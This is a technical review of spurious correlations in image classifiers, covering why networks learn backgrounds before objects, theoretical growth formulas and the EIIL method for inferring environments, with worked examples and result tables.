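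This background gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs therefore carry information about the object, but are much less reliable than those in the Waterbirds training set.

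All these figures describe networks after training. A network that learned objects first and backgrounds later could have the same gap. Measuring the gap at successive points in training would be a good test of which the network learns first, and it would avoid the problem with isolated birds.

Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds. Among those trained on the nine classes, the gap was 22.0 points for the least accurate network and 13.0 for the most accurate. These networks had different architectures and were compared after full training, so the result is weak evidence that a single network becomes less dependent on backgrounds as it trains.

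### Whether pretrained networks show the same order

Experiments on Waterbirds usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. The evidence suggests that such a network still uses the background before the bird, even though ImageNet includes many kinds of bird. Creager and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both started from pretrained networks, and Yang and colleagues could separate the groups by the network's outputs after two epochs.

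A likely reason is that pretraining provides features for scenery as well as for objects. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests an ImageNet-trained network on the images that Xiao and colleagues made. The network was right on 92% of objects against a black background and 86% against random backgrounds, so it could recognise most objects without scenery, but the wrong scenery made it less accurate. Retraining only the final layer, partly or wholly on images with random backgrounds, significantly improved both results. The final layer combines existing features into a prediction, so the network already had the object features it needed but weighted them poorly.

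In a pretrained network, the order of learning depends mostly on which existing features the network uses first for the new task. In the X-ray experiments, for example, Luo and colleagues froze the pretrained layers of their pneumonia network and trained only three new layers on top, and the network still relied heavily on the source of the images.

Networks that start from random weights show a similar pattern, perhaps with a delay. Yang and colleagues trained one from scratch on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. By the eighth epoch, it associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. Yang and colleagues expected such patterns to form slightly later without pretraining. Over eight epochs on that dataset, a network processes about two million images, compared with about 9,600 over two epochs on Waterbirds. However, the tasks also differ, and the network may have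 learned the association with leaves before the eighth epoch.

Pretraining on a broad dataset seems to reduce a network's initial reliance on backgrounds. For a ResNet-50, Xiao and colleagues measured a gap of 6.0 points after training on all of ImageNet and 14.3 after training on the nine classes alone. They tested whether finer classes or more data explained the difference and found no support for either. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network evidently still learns quickly to use the background as a cue.

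### What makes a cue easier

Most of these experiments infer from the results which cue was easier. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) instead sets the difficulty in advance, using artificial data with binary inputs. The core feature always determines the label, but it is a more complex function of the inputs than the spurious feature. The paper compares two procedures for updating a network's weights: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. At a comparable training loss, the network trained with Adam had learned more of the core feature and less of the spurious one. How strongly a network relies on a simple cue therefore depends partly on the training procedure. Adam does not eliminate this reliance, though, since Luo and colleagues found it in X-ray networks trained with Adam.

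The size of the updates also matters, because large updates can make early reliance on a cue temporary. In an experiment with coloured digits, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) classifies neurons by whether the class or the misleading cue influences them more. At a high learning rate, neurons dominated by the class tended to stay that way until the end of training, but neurons dominated by the cue did not. A large update could undo a neuron's growing reliance on the cue, and the researchers presume that errors on bias-conflicting examples caused such updates.

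A network can also learn a harder cue over an easier one if the harder cue is sufficiently more reliable. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the two-colour ColoredMNIST while holding colour's reliability fixed. ERM learned colour when many labels were flipped, but it learned shape when so few were flipped that shape became the more reliable cue. These results concern the trained model, so they don't show whether it used colour at the start.

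### Whether the background is always easier

The experiments support the claim that the order in which a network learns two cues depends on how easy each is relative to the other. On Waterbirds, the background appears to be the easier cue, perhaps partly because the backgrounds come from only four kinds of scene, while each class covers many species of bird. This claim is narrower than the general preference for backgrounds that some recent work treats as established. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists background textures, colour casts and watermarks among the simple signals that networks often rely on.

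Fazla and Hashemi also give a reason for caution about other datasets. They ranked training images by EL2N, a difficulty score based on a network's prediction errors, and trained new networks on only a tenth of the images. On Waterbirds, the hardest tenth gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth and 39.9% for the easiest, which fits the idea that images with unusual backgrounds are the hard ones. But difficulty was not a useful guide to the minority groups on two other image datasets with known spurious cues. The hardest tenth did much worse than a random tenth on both MetaShift (35.2% against 66.0%) and UrbanCars-B (28.5% against 51.1%). Average accuracy fell too, so the hardest images there may simply have been poor training material.

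*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) examines simple classifiers trained on a network's final-layer features. Whitening rescales those features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, which reduces the advantage of the simplest ones. The benefit was weaker on MultiNLI, a text dataset, where the classifier came to rely on less simple features but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. The paper's explanation is that the simplest features are not guaranteed to be the spurious ones.

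## Why an easy cue dominates early training

Predicting which of two cues a network will learn first requires a measure of ease that doesn't come from watching the network train. Theory provides one for the first steps of training, when a network behaves almost like a linear model and each feature contributes separately to the output. A feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared magnitude in the input multiplied by its correlation with the label. The contribution of a large, well-correlated background can therefore grow faster than that of the bird, even though the bird is the more reliable cue.

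### How a feature's contribution grows

Yang and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer. They describe each input as a sum of three vectors,

$$x_i = v_c + v_s + \xi_i$$

where $v_c$ is the core feature of class *c*, $v_s$ is a spurious feature and $\xi_i$ is random noise. On Waterbirds, $v_c$ would be the bird and $v_s$ the background. The label $y_i$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature vectors are at right angles to each other, so learning one does not change the response to another.

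Before training, the network outputs zero for every example, so its error on each one is simply the label. The first step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of the average of label times input. A feature that is equally common in both classes cancels out of this average, while one that occurs mostly in one class survives. Leaving out the noise, the response of the new weights to a feature *v* is proportional to

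$$v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i=\|v\|^2\,\frac{n_+(v)-n_-(v)}{n}$$

where $n_+(v)$ and $n_-(v)$ count the examples of each class that contain *v*. The magnitude enters squared because a larger feature moves the weights further, and those weights then multiply a larger input. While the outputs stay small, the errors barely change, so each later step adds about the same amount.

In the theorem, $f_t(v)$ is the network's output after *t* steps when its input is the feature *v* alone:

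$$f_t(v_c)\approx\frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\,c\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\qquad f_t(v_s)\approx\frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\,c\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here η is the step size, *d* is the number of input values, and ζ is the average slope of the network's activation function at the start of training. The class *c* is +1 or −1, and $n_c$ is the number of examples in it. $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class *c* and in the other class, *c'*. The factor in front is the same for both features, so the comparison depends only on the magnitudes and the counts.

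### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in two equal classes, with a cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time. The core feature of a class appears in all 500 examples of that class and no others, so its count term is 500/1,000, or 0.5. Each cue appears in 475 examples of its usual class and 25 of the other, so its count term is (475 − 25)/1,000, or 0.45.

The table gives the contributions for two cue sizes, leaving out the common factor and the noise. The core feature has a squared magnitude of 1 in both cases, and a positive output means the prediction is correct.

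| | Cue's squared magnitude 4 | Cue's squared magnitude 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the core feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of the cue | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Output when the cue agrees with the label | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Output when the cue misleads | −1.3 | 0.05 |

With the larger cue, the network misclassifies exactly the 50 minority examples, so the error split is perfect. With the smaller cue, it classifies every example correctly, so the error set is empty. Stopping earlier or later within this phase would not help, because every number in the table grows at the same rate and none changes sign.

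With classes of equal size and 95% agreement, the cue misleads the network only if its squared magnitude is more than 1.11 times that of the core feature. The threshold is 2 at 75% agreement and falls towards 1 as agreement approaches 100%. In this model, a cue with a smaller magnitude than the core feature never causes errors in the first steps, however well it predicts the label.

If noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each output, about 40% of the minority examples with an average output of 0.05 fall below zero, and almost none of the majority examples do. The error set would then miss many minority examples but contain almost nothing else.

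### Separable groups without errors

Even when the error set is empty, the groups differ in their outputs. In the right-hand column, the majority examples score 0.95 and the minority examples 0.05, so a method that looked for two clusters of outputs within each class could still find them. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every majority group has at least *K* examples and every minority group at most *k*, the average outputs of the two groups within a class differ by at least

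$$\frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\cdot\frac{2\|v_s\|^2(K-k)}{n}$$

apart from small error terms. The core feature does not appear in this expression, because it shifts all the examples of a class by the same amount. The result therefore guarantees that the groups are separable when *K* is much larger than *k* and the noise is modest, but not that the network misclassifies the minority. It supports clustering the outputs within each class, as their method SPARE does, more directly than it supports the error split.

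They also found a sign of this difference on CelebA by measuring which labelled attribute best matched the groups each method inferred. The groups from JTT and EIIL mainly followed the class, hair colour, while SPARE's clusters mainly followed the spurious feature, gender.

The growth formulas also allow for classes of unequal size. Applied to the Waterbirds counts, they suggest why the error set there is lopsided. Suppose both kinds of bird have a squared magnitude of 1 and both kinds of background have a squared magnitude of *m*. For a waterbird on land, the bird contributes 1,113/4,795, or 0.23, towards the right answer. The land background contributes 0.72*m* towards the wrong one, because 3,498 landbirds and only 56 waterbirds appear on land. The network therefore gets these images wrong once *m* exceeds about 0.32. For a landbird on water, the bird contributes 0.77 and the background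 only 0.18*m*, so the network gets these images wrong only if *m* exceeds about 4.2.

The early errors would therefore include the waterbirds on land but not the landbirds on water, for a wide range of background strengths. JTT's error set has a weaker form of this pattern, with most of the waterbirds on land but only about a third of the landbirds on water. The full linear model also has a constant term that favours the more common class, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation of the errors on waterbirds on water. The linear model is only a rough guide, though, because JTT's reference model was a deep, pretrained network trained for much longer.

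### The 2026 condition for simplicity bias

Fazla and Hashemi reach a similar threshold by a different route. They study the limit of very wide networks, in which a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. They assume that the kernel has a core part of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious part of strength $\beta_s$. If α is the share of examples on which the cue agrees with the label, the core and spurious contributions initially grow at rates of

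$$\frac{\beta_c}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}$$

The spurious one grows faster if and only if $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$, which they call the simplicity bias condition. With $\beta_s=4$, $\beta_c=1$ and $\alpha=0.95$, the rates are 1.8 and 0.5, as in the worked example. So the two conditions agree for equal classes, provided $\beta$ corresponds to squared magnitude in Yang and colleagues' model.

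The factor of one half comes from a different source in each paper, though. Yang and colleagues give each class its own core vector, and each vector appears in only half of the examples. In Fazla and Hashemi's setup, all examples contribute to a single core signal, but the gradient of the logistic loss has an average size of one half at the start of training.

They also prove that when the condition holds, there is an initial period in which the loss, calculated at the network's average margin, is below log 2 (about 0.69) for majority examples and above it for minority examples. Log 2 is the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of 50%. The loss on minority examples therefore rises at first, as it did in the loss curves that Nam and colleagues recorded.

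A more general version lets feature strengths vary between examples. The loss on a minority example then rises at the start only if its spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature. A waterbird in front of a faint forest could be classified correctly from the beginning, so the error set may miss part of the minority group even when the cue is strong overall.

Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition on artificial data, but there $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set the sizes of the features instead of the kernel strengths. Each input consists of two numbers, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, where *a* is +1 or −1 according to the cue. In a linear model trained on these inputs, the kernel strengths are the squares of $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$, so the condition for the first steps should be $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c^2$. They report, however, that the highest loss on minority examples changes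 where the unsquared condition predicts. The two boundaries are close at 95% agreement, where the cue has to be 1.11 times as large as the core feature under the unsquared condition and 1.05 times under the squared one. At 75% agreement, it has to be 2 times as large under the unsquared condition and 1.41 times under the squared one. Applying the condition to new data therefore requires knowing which meaning of strength is in use.

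### When the linear model has converged

Growth in a straight line cannot last, because the errors shrink as the outputs approach the labels. Yang and colleagues analyse a second phase, after roughly *d* log *d*/η steps, when the linear model that approximates the network has reached its best fit and the network is about to learn more complex functions. What matters now is how noisy each feature is relative to its size. They define the noise-to-signal ratio of a feature as $R=\sigma/\|v\|$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the feature's direction. For majority examples, they prove that

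$$|f_T(v_c)|\le\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}+\text{small terms}$$

where $R_s$ belongs to the spurious feature and $R_c$ to the core feature. If the background is ten times cleaner than the bird, the bird contributes at most 0.14 to an output whose target is 1 or −1.

The proof compares the best linear model with one that uses only the cue. On majority examples the cue always matches the label, so the cue-only model's errors come only from noise, and its loss is at most $R_s^2$. The best model's loss is therefore also at most $R_s^2$. If the best model uses the core feature, that feature's noise adds $\tfrac{1}{2}R_c^2 f_T(v_c)^2$ to its loss. This term can't exceed $R_s^2$, and rearranging gives the bound.

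The bound becomes uninformative when the two features are about equally noisy. At $R_s/R_c=0.8$ it already exceeds 1, the size of the target. The preference for the cleaner feature can also be much stronger than the bound implies. On majority examples alone, the best linear fit weights the two contributions in inverse proportion to their squared noise ratios, so a cue with half the core feature's noise ratio would contribute four times as much.

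This result requires classes of equal size and a minority share of the data that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If that share stayed at 5%, as it would in a larger version of Waterbirds built the same way, the error terms would not vanish.

Reliance on the cue also depends on noise in the core feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression in which the label depends on the core feature as the model sees it, plus noise. To measure reliance on the cue, they swap each input's core feature for an unrelated one and calculate how much the model's output still varies with the original label. Without a penalty on large weights, and with enough data to determine the solution, this reliance is zero on average, because the cue adds nothing once the model has the core feature. In Yang and colleagues' setting, the model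 sees only a noisy version of the core feature, so a clean cue stays useful even after the linear model has converged.

Bombari and Mondelli find that reliance on the cue returns when a penalty holds the weights down. For example, suppose the core feature and the cue are each +1 or −1 and agree 95% of the time, and the label equals the core feature. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the cue. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, they become 0.725 and 0.225. As the penalty grows, both weights shrink and their ratio approaches 1 to 0.9, the same as the ratio of 0.5 to 0.45 in the worked example. Very short training and a very strong penalty therefore give the two features the same relative weights. Longer training without a penalty would bring the cue's weight to 0.

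Tuning the penalty may not stop the model from relying on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when the test data resembles the training data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where the model relies on the cue and a stronger penalty would increase that reliance.

### How far the assumptions hold

Both analyses describe networks much simpler than the ones in the experiments. Yang and colleagues assume a squared loss, random starting weights, and inputs that are all about equally long and nearly perpendicular. The number of training examples and the number of hidden neurons must both exceed the number of input values by a growing margin. Fazla and Hashemi say the images in their datasets have about 50,000 input values each, and Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. For a pretrained network, the theorems are perhaps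 more useful as a picture of how a new final layer begins to weight existing features.

Yang and colleagues also assume that the linear approximation still works when the network receives a core or spurious feature by itself. They checked this with a small network on coloured digits. The result on separable groups does not need this assumption, so it is the most secure of the three. Yang and colleagues expect similar results for deeper networks but do not prove them. Fazla and Hashemi assume that separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features, whereas an ordinary network uses the same weights for both.

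### Other accounts of the same preference

Gradient starvation, another common explanation, applies once a network has learned the easy cue. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on training shrinks as the network becomes confident of the right answer. The influence is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where *m* is the margin (the output multiplied by the label). It falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 at a margin of 4.

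In the worked example, suppose that the cue alone has driven the margins to 4 on the majority and −4 on the minority. The 500 examples of a class began with a combined influence of 250. The combined influence is now about 8.5 for the 475 majority examples and 24.6 for the 25 minority examples. The total push towards the core feature has therefore fallen by 87%, and most of what remains comes from the minority. This would explain why the network learns the core feature slowly once it has learned the cue, and why it eventually learns mostly from the examples that the cue gets wrong.

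Two other accounts define simplicity by the kind of pattern a network has to fit. In the first, usually called spectral bias, networks learn functions that change slowly with the input before they learn functions that vary rapidly. The second ranks patterns by the statistics needed to detect them: networks first use differences in the average input, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and then more complex relationships. The linear growth described above is closely related to this second ordering, because the first gradient step depends only on how the average inputs of the two classes differ. Blue water changes the average image much more than a bird that varies in position and posture does, even if the bird's shape identifies the class perfectly.

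Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the model itself, and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. For *N* examples, the learner would choose the model *p* that minimises

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A background rule is cheap to describe but costs something on every exception. If a bird detector takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice above 20,000 examples. More data can therefore move a learner from the shortcut to the complex feature.

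More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits. Some images also had watermarks that indicated the label, but each environment used its own set of watermark patterns. In one experiment, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. In another, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, the networks switched to the watermarks, which predicted the label better but took more examples to learn.

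Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The prediction does use some information from training. To estimate *L*(*p*), they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured how quickly the networks' predictions improved as the number of examples grew. The results therefore show that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when several are available. The trained networks switched features gradually, whereas in the theory they drop one feature entirely when they adopt the next.

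These accounts are different theories. The growth formulas depend on the proportions of the groups, not the size of the dataset, so doubling every group in the worked example would leave the contributions at 1.8 and 0.5. In the compression account, the same doubling could change which feature the network ends up using. The two are compatible, because the formulas describe the first steps of training while Marty and colleagues compare networks at the end of it, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Bombari and Mondelli list other definitions of a simple feature, including the size of the smallest network that can learn it and the feature's size and position in the image. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research needs theories of how training produces behaviour, and they describe research on simplicity bias as still working towards an explanation.

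The growth formulas are the most relevant to the error split because they cover the period in which the reference model trains and predict which examples it gets wrong. The compression account is more relevant to whether standard training on a larger dataset would make the split unnecessary.

### The choice of optimiser

This explanation assumes ordinary gradient descent, and other optimisers can change the order in which a network learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have adopted for some large language models because it trains them faster. An update to a layer's weights is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength. SGD keeps those strengths, while Muon makes them approximately equal.

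In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a direction of strength *s* in a time proportional to 1/*s*. A direction of strength 4 takes a quarter of the time of one of strength 1, so gradient descent mostly finishes learning the stronger direction first. A simplified form of Muon learns all directions at the same speed, so weaker directions finish sooner because they don't have to grow as much. The time is proportional to √*s*, so the direction of strength 1 takes half as long as the direction of strength 4.

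Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences with handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so the digit's shape and the pixel each always indicated the right answer. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the shape for much of its training, even though many people would call the pixel the simpler cue. The network trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. SGD did better on images without the pixel, but when the researchers made the training pixel brighter, Muon did better.

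The result fits the idea that magnitude matters. A single pixel of ordinary brightness has a small magnitude compared with a whole digit, but making it ten times brighter multiplies its squared magnitude by 100. *The Rich and the Simple* found that Adam makes networks rely less on simple cues than SGD does, but Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon when the pixel was faint. They compared the networks at the point in training when each did best on images without the pixel, and someone who did not know about the cue could not have identified that point. The experiments were also small, each taking minutes.

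If Muon learns strong and weak features together, a reference model trained with it might make fewer of the mistakes that the error split needs. None of these studies tested this. Some evidence suggests that larger networks trained with more common optimisers still develop unevenly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracked the weights of image, speech and language models trained with SGD or a variant of Adam. The strongest directions in each weight matrix grew disproportionately and settled earlier than the weaker ones. However, the layers did not line up with each other in the way much linear-network theory assumes, and the measurements do not show which directions correspond to a background or an object.

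The theorems bound how much the core feature affects the prediction, but a network can represent a feature that contributes little to its output, as the experiments on retraining only the final layer showed. A reference model's errors can therefore show that it relied on the background, but it may still have learned something about birds.

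## How differences between groups become a signal for invariant learning

EIIL uses a reference model's dependence on a cue to build environments for a second model. Creager and colleagues describe three steps.

1. Take a reference model, usually one trained with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Search for the division of the training examples into two environments that most strongly violates the invariance condition for that model.
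3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariant-learning method or group DRO, treating the two environments as if someone had supplied them.

The second step keeps the reference model fixed and changes the environments, the reverse of the usual procedure in invariant learning. If the reference model relies on the background, the same output can correspond to one label in the first environment and the other label in the second. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the environments and updating the model, but found no benefit.

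### The penalty behind the search

Checking the invariance condition requires comparing expected labels at every value of the representation, which is hard when a network's outputs are continuous. EIIL therefore uses a simpler test from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues based on the condition. The test multiplies the model's output *f*(*x*) by a number *w* and checks, in each environment, whether moving *w* away from 1 would lower the loss.

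In the two-colour ColoredMNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so it matches 85% of the time in the pooled data. A model that uses only colour therefore minimises its loss on the pooled data by being 85% confident. Higher confidence would reduce the loss in the first environment, and lower confidence would reduce it in the second. For a model that used only shape, the same confidence would be best in both environments.

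The practical version of the method, IRMv1, adds the squared derivative to the loss of each environment:

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between the model's final classifier and the best one for each environment. That distance jumps at the invariant solution, which makes it unsuitable for gradient descent, whereas the derivative changes smoothly.

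### Searching over assignments

To search for environments by gradient steps, EIIL makes the assignments soft. Each training example *i* has a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment and $1-q_i$ of belonging to the second, so Waterbirds has 4,795 adjustable numbers. With the reference model $\tilde f$ frozen, the search maximises

$$C(q)=\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}q_i\,g_i\right|+\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(1-q_i)\,g_i\right|,\qquad g_i=\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell\big(w\tilde f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}$$

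The search leaves out the average loss because the goal is to violate the condition as strongly as possible, however accurate the model is. It starts from random probabilities and takes thousands of gradient steps. It then samples each example's environment from the final probabilities.

With two classes and the logistic loss, the best assignment follows directly from the formula. Let $m_i$ be the reference model's margin on example *i*, which is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. Then

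$$g_i=-\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}$$

This term is negative for every correct prediction and positive for every error. Terms of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so *C* is largest when one environment contains all the errors and the other all the correct predictions. The exact solution is therefore the error split, however confident the reference model is. Confident errors have the largest terms in absolute value. The term is 3.93 at a margin of −4 and −0.07 at a margin of 4.

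A finite gradient search may not reach the exact solution, so the environments it produced for Waterbirds may differ from the error split. The published results do not include the overlap between the two.

### Proposition 1

Creager and colleagues reach the error split by another route, which does not depend on the loss. They measure the violation by the sufficiency gap, a quantity from research on algorithmic fairness. There it measures how far the same risk score corresponds to different outcomes in different demographic groups. If *S*(*x*) is the model's output and the label is 0 or 1, the gap is

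$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_2]\,\Big|$$

Proposition 1 concerns a label *y* and a spurious feature *z* that each take two values. Suppose the reference model's output depends only on *z*. The following division then makes the gap as large as it can be:

$$e_1=\{y=z\},\qquad e_2=\{y\neq z\}$$

The proof has two cases. When *z* = 1, every label is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. When *z* = 0, the labels are reversed. The expected labels therefore differ by 1 in both cases, which is the most that two averages of zeros and ones can differ. The proposition also includes a converse, that a model using only *z* violates the condition most when the environments differ in how often *z* agrees with the label. The published proof covers the extreme case, where *z* always agrees with the label in one environment and never does in the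 other.

A model that always predicts *z* is wrong exactly when *y* ≠ *z*, so the second environment is its error set.

But a maximal gap does not guarantee a useful split. Dividing the data by class also gives a gap of 1, since every label is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. No representation can then satisfy the invariance condition, not even one based on the core feature. The error split is more useful because it can leave the core feature's relation to the label unchanged. The search objective also usually distinguishes the two splits, because dividing by class mixes errors and correct predictions in each environment, and their terms in the objective partly cancel.

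### The sufficiency gap on ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST is simple enough to calculate the expected label, which is the share of images labelled 1, for each group. The table gives these values for the supplied environments and for the groups formed by splitting the data by a colour rule's errors. Red stands for label 1.

| Images | Supplied: first | Supplied: second | Error split: correct | Error split: errors |
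|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red digits | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Green digits | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits 5 to 9, either colour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For a colour rule, the supplied environments differ by 0.1 on both red and green digits, so the sufficiency gap is 0.1. The error split raises the gap to 1. Digit shape passes the test under both splits because the dataset assigns colours by label, regardless of shape.

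Creager and colleagues describe the gap as a learning signal because the IRM penalty pushes the second model to reduce it. For a model that uses only colour and is 85% confident, the penalty, which is the sum of the squared derivatives, is about 0.015 with the supplied environments and 2.24 with the error split, roughly 150 times as much. The error split therefore discourages a second model much more strongly from using colour.

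In principle, a larger λ could make up for a smaller gap. The size of the gap matters most when chance differences between samples could hide a small gap. This is not a serious problem on ColoredMNIST, where each supplied environment has 25,000 images and a difference of 0.1 is about 20 standard errors. The signal from the supplied environments is already clear, which may be why replacing them improves the results only slightly.

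The split also changes the loss. IRM adds up the average loss of each environment, so every environment has equal weight whatever its size. Under the error split, the 15% of images with a misleading colour get half the weight. A colour rule is then right for every image in one environment and none in the other, which averages to 50%, while a shape rule is right 75% of the time in both. Shape is therefore the better cue even without the penalty.

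### Why the signal weakens

Among examples with similar outputs from the reference model, the expected label can differ greatly between environments only if those examples have different labels. A model that relies on the background gives similar outputs to waterbirds on land and landbirds on land, so the search can put them in different environments. Once the model has learned to separate the two kinds of bird, all the examples with a given output have the same label, and no way of dividing them into environments can make the expected labels differ.

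The individual terms shrink in the same way. An image misclassified at a margin of −2 has a term of 1.76, but once the model fits it at a margin of 4, the term's size drops to 0.07. This is consistent with EIIL doing better on Waterbirds when its reference model was trained for one epoch.

If the labels are noisy, a reference model that has learned the core feature still makes errors, but they mark the wrong examples, so EIIL fails. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) therefore states that one of EIIL's implicit assumptions is that the reference model relies heavily or fully on the spurious feature.

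### The binning shortcut

Creager and colleagues also propose a faster way to find environments, without gradient steps. It sorts the examples into bins so that the reference model's outputs are nearly equal within each bin. Putting each class in its own environment then makes the expected labels in a bin differ as much as possible between the two environments, which maximizes the violation in that bin.

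This rule doesn't specify how to combine halves from different bins. With ten bins, the halves can form two environments in 512 ways, all of which have the maximum gap. Most of these combinations put errors from some bins in the same environment as correct predictions from others.

A very confident reference model fills only two bins, one for each predicted class. Each bin contains correct predictions and errors, which can be combined across the bins in only two ways. Grouping the correct predictions together and the errors together gives the error split, while grouping examples with the same label gives a split by class. Creager and colleagues found that only two bins were populated on ColoredMNIST and that their shortcut amounted to splitting by errors.

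### Results on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds

For ColoredMNIST, Creager and colleagues pooled the two training environments, discarded the environment labels and used IRM to train the second model. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs. The best possible rule based only on digit shape would score about 75%.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3% | 13.8% |
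| IRM with the supplied environments | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL, gradient search | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| EIIL, error split | 73.9% | 69.0% |
| EIIL with a hand-coded colour rule as reference | 75.9% | 68.0% |
| ERM on grey images | 75.3% | 72.6% |

The error split did as well as the full search, as the formula predicts. The ERM reference model was as useful as a pure colour rule, so on this dataset it seems to come close to the model that Proposition 1 assumes. The more important result is that EIIL matched IRM without the environment labels. It is less certain that the inferred environments are better than the supplied ones. The standard deviations were 2.7 points for EIIL and 2.3 for IRM, and when Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison, EIIL scored 67.2% and IRM 66.4%.

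High test accuracy on this dataset can be misleading. With its default settings, the two-network method of Nam and colleagues scored 90.0% on the test set but 15.0% in training. It had learned to predict the opposite of the label associated with each colour, which works only because the test set reverses the correlation.

EIIL had a clearer advantage over IRM with supplied environments on a small regression task. The target was a noisy copy of one set of inputs, and a second set of inputs was a noisy copy of the target. A good model would give the first set a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The squared error in the weights was about 0.83 for ERM, 0.65 for IRM with supplied environments and 0.15 for EIIL.

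On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues passed the inferred environments to group DRO, so those results do not test the invariance penalty. The comparison with the true labels uses the same training method and settings.

| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| EIIL with group DRO | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO with true labels | 96.6% | 84.6% |

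EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO with true labels, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Training time rose only from 4.716 to 4.737 hours. Part of the remaining gap may exist because EIIL uses two environments, while the true labels define four groups. Even a perfect split by background would put the 184 images of landbirds on water in the same environment as the 56 images of waterbirds on land. Group DRO would then protect the average over both groups without protecting the waterbirds in particular.

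The published table gives no measure of variation between runs. The settings came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had chosen them using validation data, so the results are not entirely free of outside information about the groups.

### Separating the split from the penalty

The gain could come from the inferred environments, the penalty or both. Creager and colleagues tested this on Adult-Confounded, a dataset they made from 48,842 records in the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They resampled the records so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training set earned more than $50,000, among both Black and non-Black people, and reversed these rates in the test set. A rule based only on sex would therefore be right for 94% of the training set but only 6% of the test set.

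| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred environments with the penalty | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| Inferred environments without the penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| Random environments with the penalty | 94.7% | 17.6% |

The penalty had little effect with random environments, which hardly differ from each other, but it added 10.6 points with the inferred environments. The best result therefore required both the penalty and the inferred environments.

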